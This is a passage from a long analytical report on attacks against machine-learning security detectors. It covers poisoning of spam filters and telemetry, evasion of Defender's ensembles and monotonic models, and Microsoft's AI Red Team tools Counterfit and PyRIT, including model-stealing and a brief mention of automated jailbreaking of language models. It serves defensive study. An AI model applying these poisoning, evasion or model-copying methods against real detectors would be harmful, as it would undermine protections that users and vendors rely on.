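Ordinary statistical tests did not work well for this comparison. With enough messages, even tiny differences become statistically significant, so tests on large samples showed significant differences even between two versions trained on clean data. Small samples might not contain any of the victim's mail, so the tests often found no difference.

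The researchers then looked at the distribution of legitimate messages' scores, which should mostly be low. If a new version of the model wrongly treats one company's mail as spam, those messages form a small hump near the top of the range. The team measured the change with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other if each were a pile of sand. Work is the amount of sand multiplied by the distance it moves.

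Securelist doesn't give a formula. The most common definition, for scores between 0 and 1, is

$$W = \int_0^1 \left|F_{\text{old}}(s) - F_{\text{new}}(s)\right|\,ds$$

where *F*(*s*) is the share of messages with a score of *s* or less. If both versions score the same number of messages, there is an easier way to calculate it: sort each list of scores, pair the lowest with the lowest and so on upwards, and average the gaps. In this invented example, three versions score five legitimate messages.

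| Version | Scores, sorted | Distance from the old version |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 | – |
| New, clean data | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05 | 0.01 ÷ 5 = 0.002 |
| New, poisoned data | 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.95 | 0.90 ÷ 5 = 0.18 |

To judge whether a distance was unusual, the researchers measured how far apart clean versions normally are. They trained models on clean data from different periods, repeatedly drew samples of their scores, and calculated the distances between them. If 95% of the distances between clean versions in the example were below 0.004, the second version would pass and the third would not.

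The check found significant differences for the poisoned versions, except those with the delayed timestamp, and none between clean versions. Securelist concludes that it can detect most attacks of this kind in time.

How well it would protect a small company is less clear. In a realistic sample, the victim might account for one legitimate message in 10,000. If the scores of the victim's messages rose by 0.9 and all others stayed the same, the distance would be only 0.00009. A harmless retraining that raised every score by 0.001 would produce a distance about eleven times as large. Securelist says the hump would be barely noticeable in practice, but doesn't report what share of the sample came from the victim or how large the measured distances were.

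Comparing current scores can't reveal the delayed attack, because the poisoned model scores today's mail exactly as a clean one would. For this case, Securelist recommends auditing the training data in detail and testing the model's resistance to backdoors. Both timestamp attacks need messages dated later than the day they arrive, which are rare in legitimate mail unless the sender's clock is wrong. A simple audit that discarded such messages before training should stop both attacks, although Kaspersky would have to recognise the timestamps of many different mail programs. The researchers didn't report trying this.

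It is also unclear whether Kaspersky uses the Wasserstein check in production. The Securelist article starts by saying it will explain which protections the company "deployed", but it describes the check only as part of the experiments. Kaspersky's article for business readers says the team came up with a statistical test that would flag anything suspect, but doesn't mention the test running in production either.

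### A real attack on Microsoft's telemetry

Microsoft has described poisoning by real attackers. Its antivirus software sends telemetry, or reports about the files on customers' machines, which the company uses to train models and judge files' reputations. Batchelder and Jia (2013) warned in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* that somebody could send false reports.

Batchelder and Jia had already seen manipulated files. In March and April 2013 an unknown person submitted about 300 clean files containing fragments of malware signatures, and Microsoft's automatic system generated a signature that wrongly flagged clean code. About 2,000 junk files followed from late April. The two feared that the next step would be a false alarm aimed at a particular victim's software, much like the attack on the rival company's mail. They searched three months of records for such an attack and found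 six suspicious events but nothing conclusive. They also looked for fake telemetry among reports sent through the anonymity network Tor and found none, but Microsoft still added monitoring for anomalies.

Attackers did later send fake telemetry to make malware look benign, according to Parikh, Treit and Stewart's 2018 Black Hat conference talk, *Protecting the Protector, Hardening Machine Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*. Black Hat's outline of the talk dates the attack to early 2017.

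The attackers wanted to build a good reputation for a digital certificate, which a publisher uses to sign its programs. A valid signature from a trusted publisher makes a file look safer, and Microsoft has described criminals who impersonated registered businesses to obtain certificates. A new certificate has no history, so the attackers sent artificial traffic to earn it a reputation quickly. Malware signed with it would then presumably have looked more trustworthy.

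The traffic targeted Windows 8. Microsoft's team noticed it because the models could not classify an unusually large share of the incoming reports. According to Parikh and colleagues, the attackers had guessed the most important features (time, traffic and the certificate) and faked them. The team built complementary models that also used other features. Together, the models recognised the fake reports and removed them from the training data. Defender's ensemble also combines models that use different features. The investigation also uncovered low-volume attacks and attacks with unsigned files. The talk's slides don't show whether any malware got through because of the certificate.

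Microsoft removed the poison before training, whereas Kaspersky's check examines the model afterwards. Cleaning the data can in principle also stop a delayed attack, because the poisoned records are in the data even while the model behaves normally. But it works only if the fake records differ from real ones in some feature the vendor examines. In 2017 the large share of unclassified traffic exposed the attackers. A hundred thousand spam messages, sent from many addresses to many customers, might attract much less attention.

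## Microsoft's tests of its Defender ensemble and its monotonic models

When attackers sent Microsoft fake telemetry to build up a certificate's reputation, Microsoft detected them with models that relied on different features. It also uses varied models to defend against evasion, on the theory that several are harder to fool than one. Its researchers tested this first on neural networks trained for a study, and then on the layer of Defender that combines the cloud models' outputs. In late 2018 the company added monotonic models, whose malicious score an attacker can't lower by adding features.

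### Attacking models that observe behaviour

*Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models* (2017), by Stokes, Wang and colleagues from Microsoft Research and the University of Texas at Arlington, describes attacks on neural networks that classify a program by what it does while Microsoft's antivirus engine emulates it. A static detector can extract little from packed malware, but during emulation the malware unpacks itself into memory, where the engine can read its text. The engine also logs the program's API calls, which are requests to Windows for services such as opening a file.

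These networks were stand-ins. In the conference version of the paper, *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Detection Models*, Stokes, Wang and colleagues (2019) report that they trained the networks on logs from a production version of the engine and that Microsoft had used the same data to train production detectors. But neither version of the paper identifies any of the attacked networks as part of a product.

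The logs yielded tens of millions of possible yes-or-no features. A feature might record that a particular string appeared in memory, that the program made a the same call with a particular value, or that it made three specific calls in a row. The team kept the 50,000 most informative features and trained networks with one to four hidden layers on about 1.5 million examples. The networks misclassified less than 0.5% of the test files. But many files had identical features, and when the researchers counted each combination only once, the error rate rose to between 1.1% and 1.2%.

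Stokes and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker, who knew every weight and threshold, including those of every network in an ensemble. They thought an attacker would probably need a targeted phishing campaign to steal a cloud model, but could much more easily extract one from a customer's machine.

The attack ran for up to 20 rounds. In each round, it used the gradient to choose one feature, changed that feature and checked the verdict. One version switched off features that pointed to malware, another switched on features that pointed to benign software, and a third alternated between the two. Switching features off generally worked better than switching them on. The researchers considered this good news for defenders, because removing behaviour from malware takes more work than adding it.

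This was a feature-space attack, so the researchers did not alter any malware. They acknowledged that removing important malicious features might leave a harmless program, but assumed that a malware author could reach the same goal another way, for instance by saving data to a file instead of the Windows registry, where programs keep their settings. They also assumed that malware would not detect the emulation and stop its malicious behavior.

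### Why an ensemble did best

The team tested three defences. The first was defensive distillation, which later failed for Kaspersky. The second was weight decay, which penalises large weights during training so that a small change to the input should affect the score less. The third was an ensemble of three or five networks that decided by majority vote.

Stokes and colleagues published the attack results as charts, so the table gives only a rough upper limit for the most successful attack on any of the networks after 20 changes.

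| Defence | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | up to 30% |
| Distillation, stronger setting | up to 20% |
| Weight decay, weaker setting | up to 30% |
| Weight decay, stronger setting | up to 40% |
| Three networks voting | up to 12% |
| Five networks voting | up to 10% |

Among the defences, only the strongest weight-decay settings, which the researchers rejected, greatly reduced accuracy on unaltered files. According to the abstracts of both versions, all three defences reduced successful attacks, but the 2017 text describes weight decay as less effective than no defence.

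A vote helps because the attacker has to fool most of the networks. Suppose an attack fools each of five networks with probability *p*, and its success against one is independent of its success against the others. The chance of fooling at least three is

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

If *p* is 25%, *P* is about 10%, but if *p* is 89%, as in Kaspersky's attack, *P* is about 99%. Voting therefore lowers the success rate of a weak attack but raises that of a strong one. An attack limited to 20 changes among 50,000 features is fairly weak, so the results in the table may not hold for an attacker who can make hundreds of changes.

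The five networks are also unlikely to err independently, because networks trained on similar data learn similar associations. This is why attacks on Kaspersky's proxy models carried over to the target. If the same changes always fooled all five networks, *P* would equal *p* and the vote would give no added protection. The ensemble's success suggests that its networks made somewhat different mistakes, but neither version of the paper explains how the networks differed or how the attack chose a feature when their gradients disagreed. If the attack followed only one network's gradient, the test would understate the danger to the whole ensemble.

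The researchers also didn't state which detection threshold they used in the attacks. They wanted a false positive rate of 0.01%, but they measured the networks' error rates at a threshold of 0.5, which produces more false alarms than that. If the attacks also used 0.5, the same networks would be easier to evade at the higher threshold a product needs.

In the conference version, the researchers concluded that no defence was completely effective, and that even the ensemble only made the attack take longer.

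### How Defender combines its classifiers

Parikh and colleagues cited the study in their 2018 Black Hat talk as support for using ensembles. Defender's ensemble uses stacking rather than a simple vote. The outputs of a first level of classifiers become the features of a second model, which engineers train to give a verdict. This second model can learn which classifiers are reliable and in what combinations.

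The team wanted first-level classifiers that would make different mistakes, so it varied their features, training methods, training data and settings. The talk's slides list nine of them, including these:

| What the classifier examines | Type of model | Number of features |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the PE file | Decision trees | over 10,000 |
| Features chosen by researchers | Decision trees | over 190,000 |
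| Behaviour | Decision trees | over 6 million |
| Fingerprints shared by similar files | Linear model | over 10 million |
| Results of emulation | Neural network | over 150,000 |
| Results of detonation | Neural network | over 10 million |

A small attack in central and western Canada illustrates the advantage of stacking over voting. Of the four first-level classifiers that returned scores for the malicious file, three gave it less than 0.1, and the fourth, which used the researchers' features, gave it 0.99. A majority vote would have missed the file. Defender's stacked models at the time scored it 0.27, 0.84 and 0.91, and the last score was high enough to count as malware.

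Most classifiers produce no score for most files. A model for PDF documents can't score a Windows program, and a detonation result may not exist yet. The team therefore gave the stacked model inputs showing which scores were missing, and also how far each file lay from the centres of groups of similar files. In one of the team's examples, only two classifiers produced scores and both rated the file clean, yet the stacked model scored it 0.92. The model had presumably learned that this pattern of scores and gaps was typical of malware. Using such patterns makes the model more flexible than a vote, but also makes it harder to predict what an attacker could get past it.

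The ensemble accounted for 12% of the threats that Defender's cloud service blocked.

### Three stress tests

Parikh and colleagues then tested how well the stacked model would perform if some of its inputs became unreliable. They tested only Defender's ensemble layer, or a version of it. The slides don't specify whether the tested version was serving customers.

In the first test, the team imitated an attacker who controls a single model by corrupting the output of one first-level classifier for a growing share of files. The team concluded that the ensemble withstood this at a false positive rate of 1%, but showed the result only as a chart.

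The second test added classifiers that answered at random, as a broken or sabotaged model might. This is the only test with printed figures.

| Random classifiers added | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.18% | 0.87% |
| 2 | 96.12% | 0.88% |
| 4 | 96.04% | 0.89% |
| 6 | 95.89% | 0.89% |
| 8 | 95.85% | 0.90% |
| 10 | 95.85% | 0.91% |

With ten random classifiers, the ensemble missed about 34 more of every 10,000 malicious files and wrongly flagged about 4 more of every 10,000 benign ones. The team reasonably called this loss negligible. But the slides show the random classifiers in the training stage, so the stacked model could learn from the labels to ignore their outputs. If a classifier is reliable during training and an attacker takes it over later, the stacked model will still rely on it. The first test is closer to that situation.

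For the third test, the team flipped the values of the ensemble's two most influential inputs, again for a growing share of files. This should be the hardest of the three tests because the stacked model depends most on those inputs. In its slides, the team plotted the outcome but gave no numerical result or conclusion.

All the detection rates depend heavily on the test data. Elsewhere in the slides, a stacked model caught only 9% of the malware in a test set that the team had separated from the training data by date, but 92% during an hour of live traffic. Some of the model's features revealed the correct labels, and the detection rate fell to 82% once the team removed the ones it knew about. The slides don't explain the 9%, or say whether the team had removed these features before the stress tests.

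The tests also used a much looser threshold than Defender could use for blocking. The cloud service received about 2.3 billion queries a day. If nearly all of them concerned benign files, a false positive rate of 0.87% would mean about 20 million false alarms a day. The slides mention a false positive rate of 0.0001% for one of the first-level models at a score above 0.9. A stricter threshold is easier to evade, so the ensemble may not have been as resistant at the threshold customers had as it was at a 1% false positive rate.

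### Changes that fool many classifiers together

In all three tests, the team changed the ensemble's inputs directly. A real attacker changes a file, which may change the output of every classifier that uses the altered part. The first-level classifiers have different designs, but some use the same information. For example, three of the nine use fingerprints of similar files, and two use the features researchers chose. Repacking a program can change its fingerprints, size and section statistics at once.

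An attacker who adds a convincing signature or a large amount of ordinary text to a file wants every affected classifier to err in the same direction. Random answers can't imitate this, because ten random classifiers err in both directions and many of their errors cancel out. In the Canadian attack, one confident classifier was enough to expose the file, but only because the file had not fooled that classifier too.

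A more realistic test would run every first-level classifier on altered files that still work, then check the final verdict. Parikh and colleagues advised other defenders to work out the most likely attacks and test those, but they didn't report such a test themselves.

### Models that count only malicious features

In July 2019 Microsoft published *New machine learning model sifts through the good to unearth the bad*, a blog post about a defence against one kind of mistake that models share. Criminals often add features of clean software, such as a valid digital signature, to malware. An ordinary model treats these features as evidence that a file is clean, while a monotonic model ignores them.

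Microsoft's first monotonic models used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. In the monotonic version, no weight may be negative:

$$s(x) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j w_j x_j\Big), \qquad w_j \ge 0, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x*ⱼ is 1 if the file has feature *j* and 0 if it doesn't, *w*ⱼ is the feature's weight, and *b* is the total for a file with no features. When an attacker adds a feature, the total rises by *w*ⱼ, or stays the same if *w*ⱼ is zero, so the score can't fall.

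Here is an invented example with four features:

| | Weight in the ordinary model | Weight in the monotonic model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −3 | −3 |
| Encrypts many files | 4 | 3.5 |
| Deletes backups | 2 | 2 |
| Has a trusted signature | −3 | 0 |
| Contains ordinary menu text | −1.5 | 0 |

A piece of ransomware encrypts files and deletes backups. The ordinary model's total is −3 + 4 + 2 = 3, which gives a score of 0.95. With a threshold of 0.9, both models detect the ransomware:

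| Version of the ransomware | Ordinary score | Monotonic score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| With a signature and menu text added | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Original, but no longer deletes backups | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The added signature and menu text let the ransomware evade the ordinary model but have no effect on the monotonic one. Removing a malicious feature lets it evade both.

A legitimate backup program might encrypt files, delete old backups, have a trusted signature and contain menu text, the same four features as the disguised ransomware. The ordinary model passes both programs, and the monotonic model flags both. The vendor could stop the false alarm by raising the monotonic model's threshold above 0.92, but then the model would also miss the ransomware. This is why a monotonic model usually catches less malware than an ordinary one at the same false positive rate.

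### What the guarantee costs

Microsoft took the method from Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, a paper by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. They define a detector *f* as monotonic if

$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \le f(x')$$

where *x* ≤ *x*′ means that no feature has a lower value in the second file than in the first.

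The guarantee helps only if attackers can easily raise the features but not lower them. The researchers therefore kept eight of 13 feature groups from an earlier detector, modifying some of them. For example, they kept features based on the files a program opens, because malware can open extra files but may need the ones it already uses. They dropped network addresses, which an attacker can easily replace.

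The researchers had to invert some features. An attacker can easily strip a signature from a file but can't easily obtain one from a company such as Microsoft, so the feature became "not signed by this trusted company", and removing a signature raises the score. This lets a monotonic model give some credit for a good signature, but the guarantee fails if criminals obtain one. Microsoft's monotonic models avoid that risk by ignoring certificates. The Berkeley team had reduced it by trusting only well-known signers that had signed at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in its data.

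The team trained decision-tree models on scans of over a million programs from VirusTotal and tested them on files scanned after those in the training data. The ordinary model used all the features, and the monotonic model used the reduced set. Averaged over five test periods, the results were:

| Model | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 0.9% |
| Monotonic | 61.9% | 1.0% |

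Incer and colleagues called the difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. Part of it comes from the discarded features and part from the constraint itself. The researchers didn't publish a test that separates the two.

The researchers recovered most of the loss by running both models and flagging a file if either one did. In one version, a monotonic model that detected 56% of malware and an ordinary one that detected 69% together caught 73%, with a false positive rate of 1.1%. An attacker limited to the changes the researchers considered easy could not hide the 56% that the monotonic model caught. Only the ordinary model caught the other 17%, and an attacker could get those files through.

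### Ways past a monotonic model

The 56% figure follows mathematically from the model's design, and the researchers didn't test it by altering malware. It holds only if they judged correctly what attackers can change. They expected a determined attacker to find other ways to do the same things, and hoped only to make evasion harder.

In the Microsoft Research study, removing malicious features generally worked better against the networks than adding benign ones, so a monotonic model would not have blocked the more effective attack. Removing features can also be easy outside PE files, as in Palo Alto's attacks, which left out header fields and rewrote suspicious-looking code.

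Malware can also hide its features by recognising an emulator or a sandbox and holding back its malicious behaviour, so the detector never records it. Stokes and colleagues assumed that malware would not do this. Berkeley's monotonic model relied partly on sandbox records, so it would be vulnerable too.

Less obviously, adding something to a file can lower a feature's value. For example, adding plain text reduces the percentage of a file that is encrypted, and inserting an extra API call can break up a sequence of three calls that a feature records. Berkeley's team dropped its API sequences partly for this reason, while the networks in the Microsoft Research study used runs of three calls. Making all of a model's weights positive would not protect it from such changes.

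This may help explain a result from Endgame's 2019 evasion contest. ESET's entrant used added text to evade the MalConv variant that counted only signs of malware, even though that variant was meant to resist this kind of attack. Added text should not help malware evade a fully monotonic model. The network read raw bytes, so the text may have changed which bytes it took into account.

### Monotonic models in Defender

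Microsoft deployed its first monotonic models in Defender's cloud service in late 2018 and was running three by July 2019, each for a different kind of attack. One of them uniquely blocked malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month. Microsoft acknowledged that monotonic models caught less malware overall than an unconstrained model, but showed the difference only in a chart.

The 200,000 figure is good evidence that the model was useful to customers, assuming that "uniquely" means no other classifier would have blocked those files at the time. It is weaker evidence that the model resists evasion, because any model that works differently from the others will catch some files they miss, whether or not anyone disguised those files. Microsoft didn't report how many of the blocked files contained added clean features, or how many benign files the model blocked by mistake.

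The number is also small compared with Defender's total. Microsoft's *Inside out*, an overview of Defender's technology, mentions 5 billion threats caught on devices each month. Even if the monotonic model had blocked ten threats on each of the 200,000 devices, those would be only 0.04% of that total. But simpler methods probably caught most of the 5 billion, and a model with a small share can still be important if it catches threats that all the others miss.

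Microsoft runs the monotonic models alongside the ordinary ones and feeds all their results into the stacked ensembles. In the Berkeley design, either model can flag a file on its own, so adding clean features can never cancel the monotonic model's alarm. A stacked model weighs that alarm against the other scores, which can fall when an attacker adds clean features, so the monotonic model's guarantee doesn't automatically extend to Defender's final verdict. The unique blocks suggest that the monotonic model's alarm often determines the verdict anyway, but Microsoft didn't publish a test of how often clean additions change the ensemble's decision.

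In its post, Microsoft called its monotonic models "key to preventing this type of attack", referring to the game strings that had got malware past Cylance's product. This is reasonable to expect of the models themselves, but the post doesn't report testing the altered files on Defender. Its example of malware the models can identify is LockerGoga, a ransomware family whose developers signed their files with trusted certificates. The post doesn't state how many LockerGoga files the models caught.

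### How much the company's own tests contributed

Microsoft's own testing was probably not the main reason it adopted monotonic models. The company credited the Berkeley paper, which appeared in March 2018, several months before Microsoft first deployed them. None of Microsoft's published tests included a monotonic model, and the Cylance attack came too late to have prompted the change.

The earlier work may still have helped. Parikh's team had seen attackers exploit a certificate's reputation, and the stacked ensemble let Microsoft add a model that would have caught too little malware on its own. Jack Stokes, who led the Microsoft Research study, is among the colleagues thanked in the Black Hat slides, so the two groups were in contact. But Defender's ensemble was already in use when it stopped the Emotet outbreak in early February 2018, less than two months after the study appeared, so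 the study probably confirmed a design the Defender team had already chosen.

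## Microsoft's AI Red Team and the Counterfit tool

The Microsoft Research study and the Defender stress tests were separate projects. Microsoft also has a permanent group, the AI Red Team, that attacks the company's AI systems. In May 2021 the group publicly released Counterfit, the program it used to automate its attacks.

### Who was on the team and what it attacked

Microsoft officially set up its AI Red Team in 2018, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). At first the team looked for ordinary security holes and tried evasion attacks on "classical" models, which sort or score inputs rather than generate text. CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) instead dates the team's launch, by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, to 2019.

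By 2021, Microsoft's AI Red Team was led by Will Pearce, who had previously worked breaking into computer networks with their owners' permission. He described the job in *Red-teaming AI with CounterFit*, an episode of Microsoft's Security Unlocked podcast. He knew how to run an attack, and worked with a couple of experienced data scientists and machine-learning engineers who understood the algorithms better than he did.

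If a product was already on sale, Pearce usually set it up in the team's own Azure account, as a customer would, attacked it, and sent the developers a report. If a product was unfinished, or a failure would be especially harmful, the team agreed on a formal project and rules of engagement with the developers. The report listed the attacks and recommended repairs. The developers were responsible for making the repairs, a division of labour that Bullwinkel and colleagues also describe.

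Kaspersky's researchers measured one kind of attack on one network in detail and published the percentages. A standing red team covers many systems and can test them again after a repair, but it writes mainly for colleagues, so outsiders see very little of its work.

Pearce found it hard to convince developers that his results mattered. A network attacker can show that he has taken over an administrator's account, whereas an attacker who makes a model mistake a dog for a cat shows only that the model can fail, and developers may not see why they should care.

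Pearce wanted teams to test models the way companies already scan their networks, by listing the weaknesses, fixing them, and scanning again the next month. They could scan a model before and after release. When Microsoft announced Counterfit, it reported that its red team routinely replayed known attacks against the company's production AI services and was trying the tool on models still in development. It didn't say how many services the team had scanned or how many weaknesses the developers had fixed.

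Unlike a network scan, which can confirm that an administrator has installed a particular patch, a second evasion scan shows only that the same algorithms now succeed less often. A different algorithm might still succeed.

### The survey of 28 organisations

Microsoft justified Counterfit's release with a survey in which 25 of 28 organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that they interviewed a developer of machine-learning models and someone responsible for security at each organisation, though sometimes one person held both roles. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees.

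The paper gives two figures for its main result. According to the introduction, 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the tools. In the detailed findings, three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer, and 22 of the other 25 organisations lacked the tools. These figures are 89% and 88%, so the discrepancy hardly matters.

Ten of the 28 organisations surveyed were cybersecurity companies. Siva Kumar and colleagues don't break the answers down by industry, but at least seven of the ten must have been among those without suitable tools, because only three organisations said they secured their machine-learning systems and the three that gave no answer were all government bodies. The paper doesn't report how many of the ten sold detectors.

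Only five organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Many security analysts assumed that popular toolkits for building models were already protected. Ten organisations named poisoning as the attack that would hurt them most, and only two named evasive inputs.

The sample was small and unrepresentative, with no start-ups and mostly organisations in the United States or Europe. The survey is also nearly seven years old. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), an interview study inspired by the survey, cites a separate 72-participant study that also found little awareness of such threats among people who build models.

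Siva Kumar and colleagues called for a public catalogue of attacks, automatic attack tests during software development, and red teams for machine learning. They said Facebook was the first company to have an AI red team, although Microsoft now says its own began in 2018. ATLAS became the catalogue, and Counterfit was an attempt to provide the automatic tests.

### What Counterfit consists of

Pearce had been writing a separate script for each attack, which took too long with so many models to test. Existing tools usually handled only one or two kinds of data. He combined his scripts into one command-line program, modelled on the tools that network attackers used.

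| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Target | Passes inputs to a model and returns its answers |
| Attack libraries | Supply the algorithms that decide how to change an input |
| Scan | Runs one or more attacks with default, random or chosen settings |
| Log | Records the inputs and the model's answers |

In Counterfit, a target is a wrapper, a short piece of code that lets an attack algorithm treat different models the same way. The algorithm sends an input and receives an output, whether the model is a file on the tester's computer or a service on the internet.

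The first version of Counterfit took its attack algorithms from two public libraries, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and TextAttack, and used them for evasion attacks on images, text and tables of numbers. In December 2021 Microsoft added attacks that copy a model or extract information about its training data, as well as AugLy, a library of everyday distortions such as blurring and cropping.

The same update let Counterfit accept web pages and Windows programs as input, so in principle it could be used against phishing and malware detectors. But the project page, Microsoft's *Counterfit*, lists attacks only for text, images and tables. Its practice targets include models for film reviews, satellite images and credit-card fraud, but no malware detector.

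An anti-malware vendor could attack its detector's features as a table of numbers. This would be a feature-space attack like Kaspersky's, but without the constraints that Kaspersky's researchers added to protect the program. Matilda Rhode, an Airbus security researcher quoted in Microsoft's announcement, stressed the need to find out where such attacks can be carried out on real inputs.

### One run, from target to report

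The project page gives a short example in which Counterfit attacks the credit-card fraud model with an algorithm called HopSkipJump. A full test along those lines would go roughly like this:

1. The tester writes the target, which loads the model and supplies some transactions, including a fraudulent one that the model catches.
2. The tester picks an attack that works on tables. HopSkipJump does, and it needs only the model's verdicts.
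3. The algorithm starts from a transaction that the model accepts and moves its values towards those of the fraudulent one, stopping just before the verdict changes. It then tries small random variations to find a direction that allows it to get closer still, and repeats the process.
4. Counterfit passes each version to the model through the target and logs the answer.
5. The tester examines the result, tries other attacks, and writes a report for the model's developers.
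6. After the developers have changed the model, the tester runs the same attacks again and compares the results.

The run produces a set of numbers that is close to the fraudulent transaction and that the model classifies as legitimate. A criminal may not be able to make such a transaction, because some of the values may be outside their control, so somebody who knows the system has to check.

Pearce gave a more realistic example involving software that reads expense receipts. An employee changes one digit to turn a $20 receipt into a $30 one, and gains $10. Many such systems send a receipt to a human whenever the model's confidence is below, say, 90%, so the altered receipt has to fool the model while keeping its confidence at or above that threshold.

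Counterfit's log is useful even if the attack fails. Pearce complained that many machine-learning systems recorded usage but kept no logs designed for security. A company can use Counterfit's log to learn what an attack looks like from the model's side, then watch for that pattern in real traffic.

### Copying a spam filter that leaked its scores

Pearce's main example of stealing a model came from research he did before joining Microsoft. A commercial spam filter wrote its scores into the headers of the e-mails it processed, where any recipient could read them. He and his colleagues sent the filter a large public collection of e-mails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, and recorded the score for each. They then trained their own model to predict the scores from the text, and used it to work out which words improved an e-mail's score and which worsened it.

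Pearce didn't name the filter on the podcast, but the details match Silent Break Security's attack on Proofpoint's e-mail filter. According to MITRE's entry on that case, the scores ran from about 1 to 999, with higher scores for safer messages. The copy was a neural network whose input was the words in a message, without their order.

The scores made the model much easier to copy, because each one showed how far a message was from the threshold. This case is better evidence than the gym-malware tests for Anderson's advice to hide scores, although Kaspersky's proxies show that an attacker can also copy a model from verdicts alone.

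The code for the original attack was spread over about 15 files and several services. Counterfit was meant to put such an attack in one place so that others could repeat it. Its name also comes from this attack. To "fit" a model is to train it, and to "counterfit" one is to steal it. When one of the podcast's hosts asked how the tool helps prevent theft, Pearce answered that it doesn't, because it is a tool for attackers.

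### The two exercises in ATLAS

MITRE lists two exercises from this period, both in 2020. In the first, the AI Red Team set out to disrupt an internal service on Azure. The team gathered information about the service's model, used a valid account to enter the network, and found the model file and training data, which it copied out using ordinary hacking methods. With its own copy of the model, the team could prepare evasive inputs offline, as a white-box attacker. It then found an exposed interface to the live model, checked that the inputs worked on the production system, and sent them again to carry out the attack. According to MITRE, the team achieved its goals.

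This is one of the few published exercises in which a company's staff attacked a live service from beginning to end. It also makes the white-box assumption more realistic, since the team broke in to get the model, whereas Kaspersky's researchers already had theirs. But the team started with a valid account, and MITRE doesn't explain how the team got it, so the exercise is little help in judging how hard it would be for an outsider to get one.

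The second exercise, in February 2020, targeted a new product for running AI "at the edge", meaning on devices close to where the data originates. MITRE credits the exercise to the Azure Red Team. The team downloaded the public model that the product's model was based on, sent it queries and studied the answers. It then built a system that kept altering an image, in ways a person would not notice, until the model misclassified it. Pearce joined Microsoft later that year, so this system was not Counterfit.

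MITRE names the product as the target, but the team sent its queries to the public version of the model. The entry doesn't make clear whether the final image also fooled the version inside the product. The same doubt applies to Palo Alto's domain-name test. Neither Microsoft entry includes a success rate, the number of inputs tried or a fix.

Neither exercise tested a security detector. The edge product's model classified images, and MITRE doesn't describe the Azure service as one that detects malware, spam or attacks. The AI Red Team appears to have published no results against Microsoft's own malware or spam detectors. A different group, Parikh's team, ran the Defender stress tests. The red team may well have attacked Defender's models privately, since its early work included evading classical models and Pearce cited malware classifiers and spam filters as examples of what an attacker might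 want to evade.

In 2023 Microsoft described another exercise, in which its red team used only traditional hacking methods and assumed an attacker who knew nothing about AI. The team examined weak encryption, badly configured workspaces and storage that too many people could open. It also showed that an attacker could hide malware in a model file and have it run when somebody loaded the model. A company that downloads a public model as the basis for a detector would be exposed to this attack even if the detector resisted evasion well.

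### Whether a public attack tool helps attackers

Anyone could download Counterfit. Nic Fillingham, one of the podcast's hosts, asked Pearce how Microsoft would keep it from becoming a toolkit for criminals. Pearce admitted he had no good answer. He thought attackers would go after machine learning anyway, and he hoped that making attacks easier for everybody would lead organisations to protect themselves, which he summarised as "offense drives defense". He also said that criminals were not really considering such attacks yet, and that Microsoft might be early or might be completely wrong.

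Network security partly supports his reply. Attack tools such as Metasploit have been public for years, and companies use them to check whether they have closed known holes. But software vendors can usually close a hole with a patch, and Kaspersky's experiments with defences produced no comparable patch for a malware detector. If a vendor learns from a public tool that its model is easy to fool, and nobody knows how to fix it, the vendor gains less than Pearce's argument suggests.

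The harm was probably small too. Counterfit only made public attack algorithms easier to use, and those algorithms were not designed to keep altered malware working. Criminals also have simpler methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of 100 phishing pages that may have been designed to fool a detector. Their makers had cropped, masked or stretched logos, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. The evasion contests had also rewarded simple tricks.

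There is also little evidence that Counterfit has helped. Soon after its release, the hosts asked Pearce for examples of its use in practice, and he didn't think there were any. Microsoft later reported that organisations of all sizes had downloaded it heavily, but downloads don't show whether anyone repaired a model as a result.

### From Counterfit to PyRIT

In 2023 Microsoft and MITRE connected Counterfit to CALDERA, MITRE's program for imitating attackers, so that testers could combine attacks on models with ordinary hacking. Development seems to have stopped later that year. According to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, the code last changed on 4 October 2023, and the project had 24 open issues in March 2025. Microsoft had not formally archived it by then, but a vendor using Counterfit today would probably have to maintain the code itself.

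By then the team's work had changed. Siva Kumar told CSO Online that the team's existing tool "broke" when OpenAI's GPT-4 arrived. This was probably because a program can compare a classifier's label with the correct one, whereas a language model returns text, and something has to judge whether that text is harmful. The model can also answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next.

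PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, replaced Counterfit. It began in 2022 as another set of scripts, according to SecurityWeek, and was released in February 2024 (Microsoft, 2024). As in Counterfit, one part connects to the target and others carry out the attack. PyRIT also has collections of prompts, converters that rephrase or encode them, and scorers that rate the answers, sometimes with the help of another language model. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that PyRIT could also help attackers, since it can automatically use uncensored models to break another model's safeguards.

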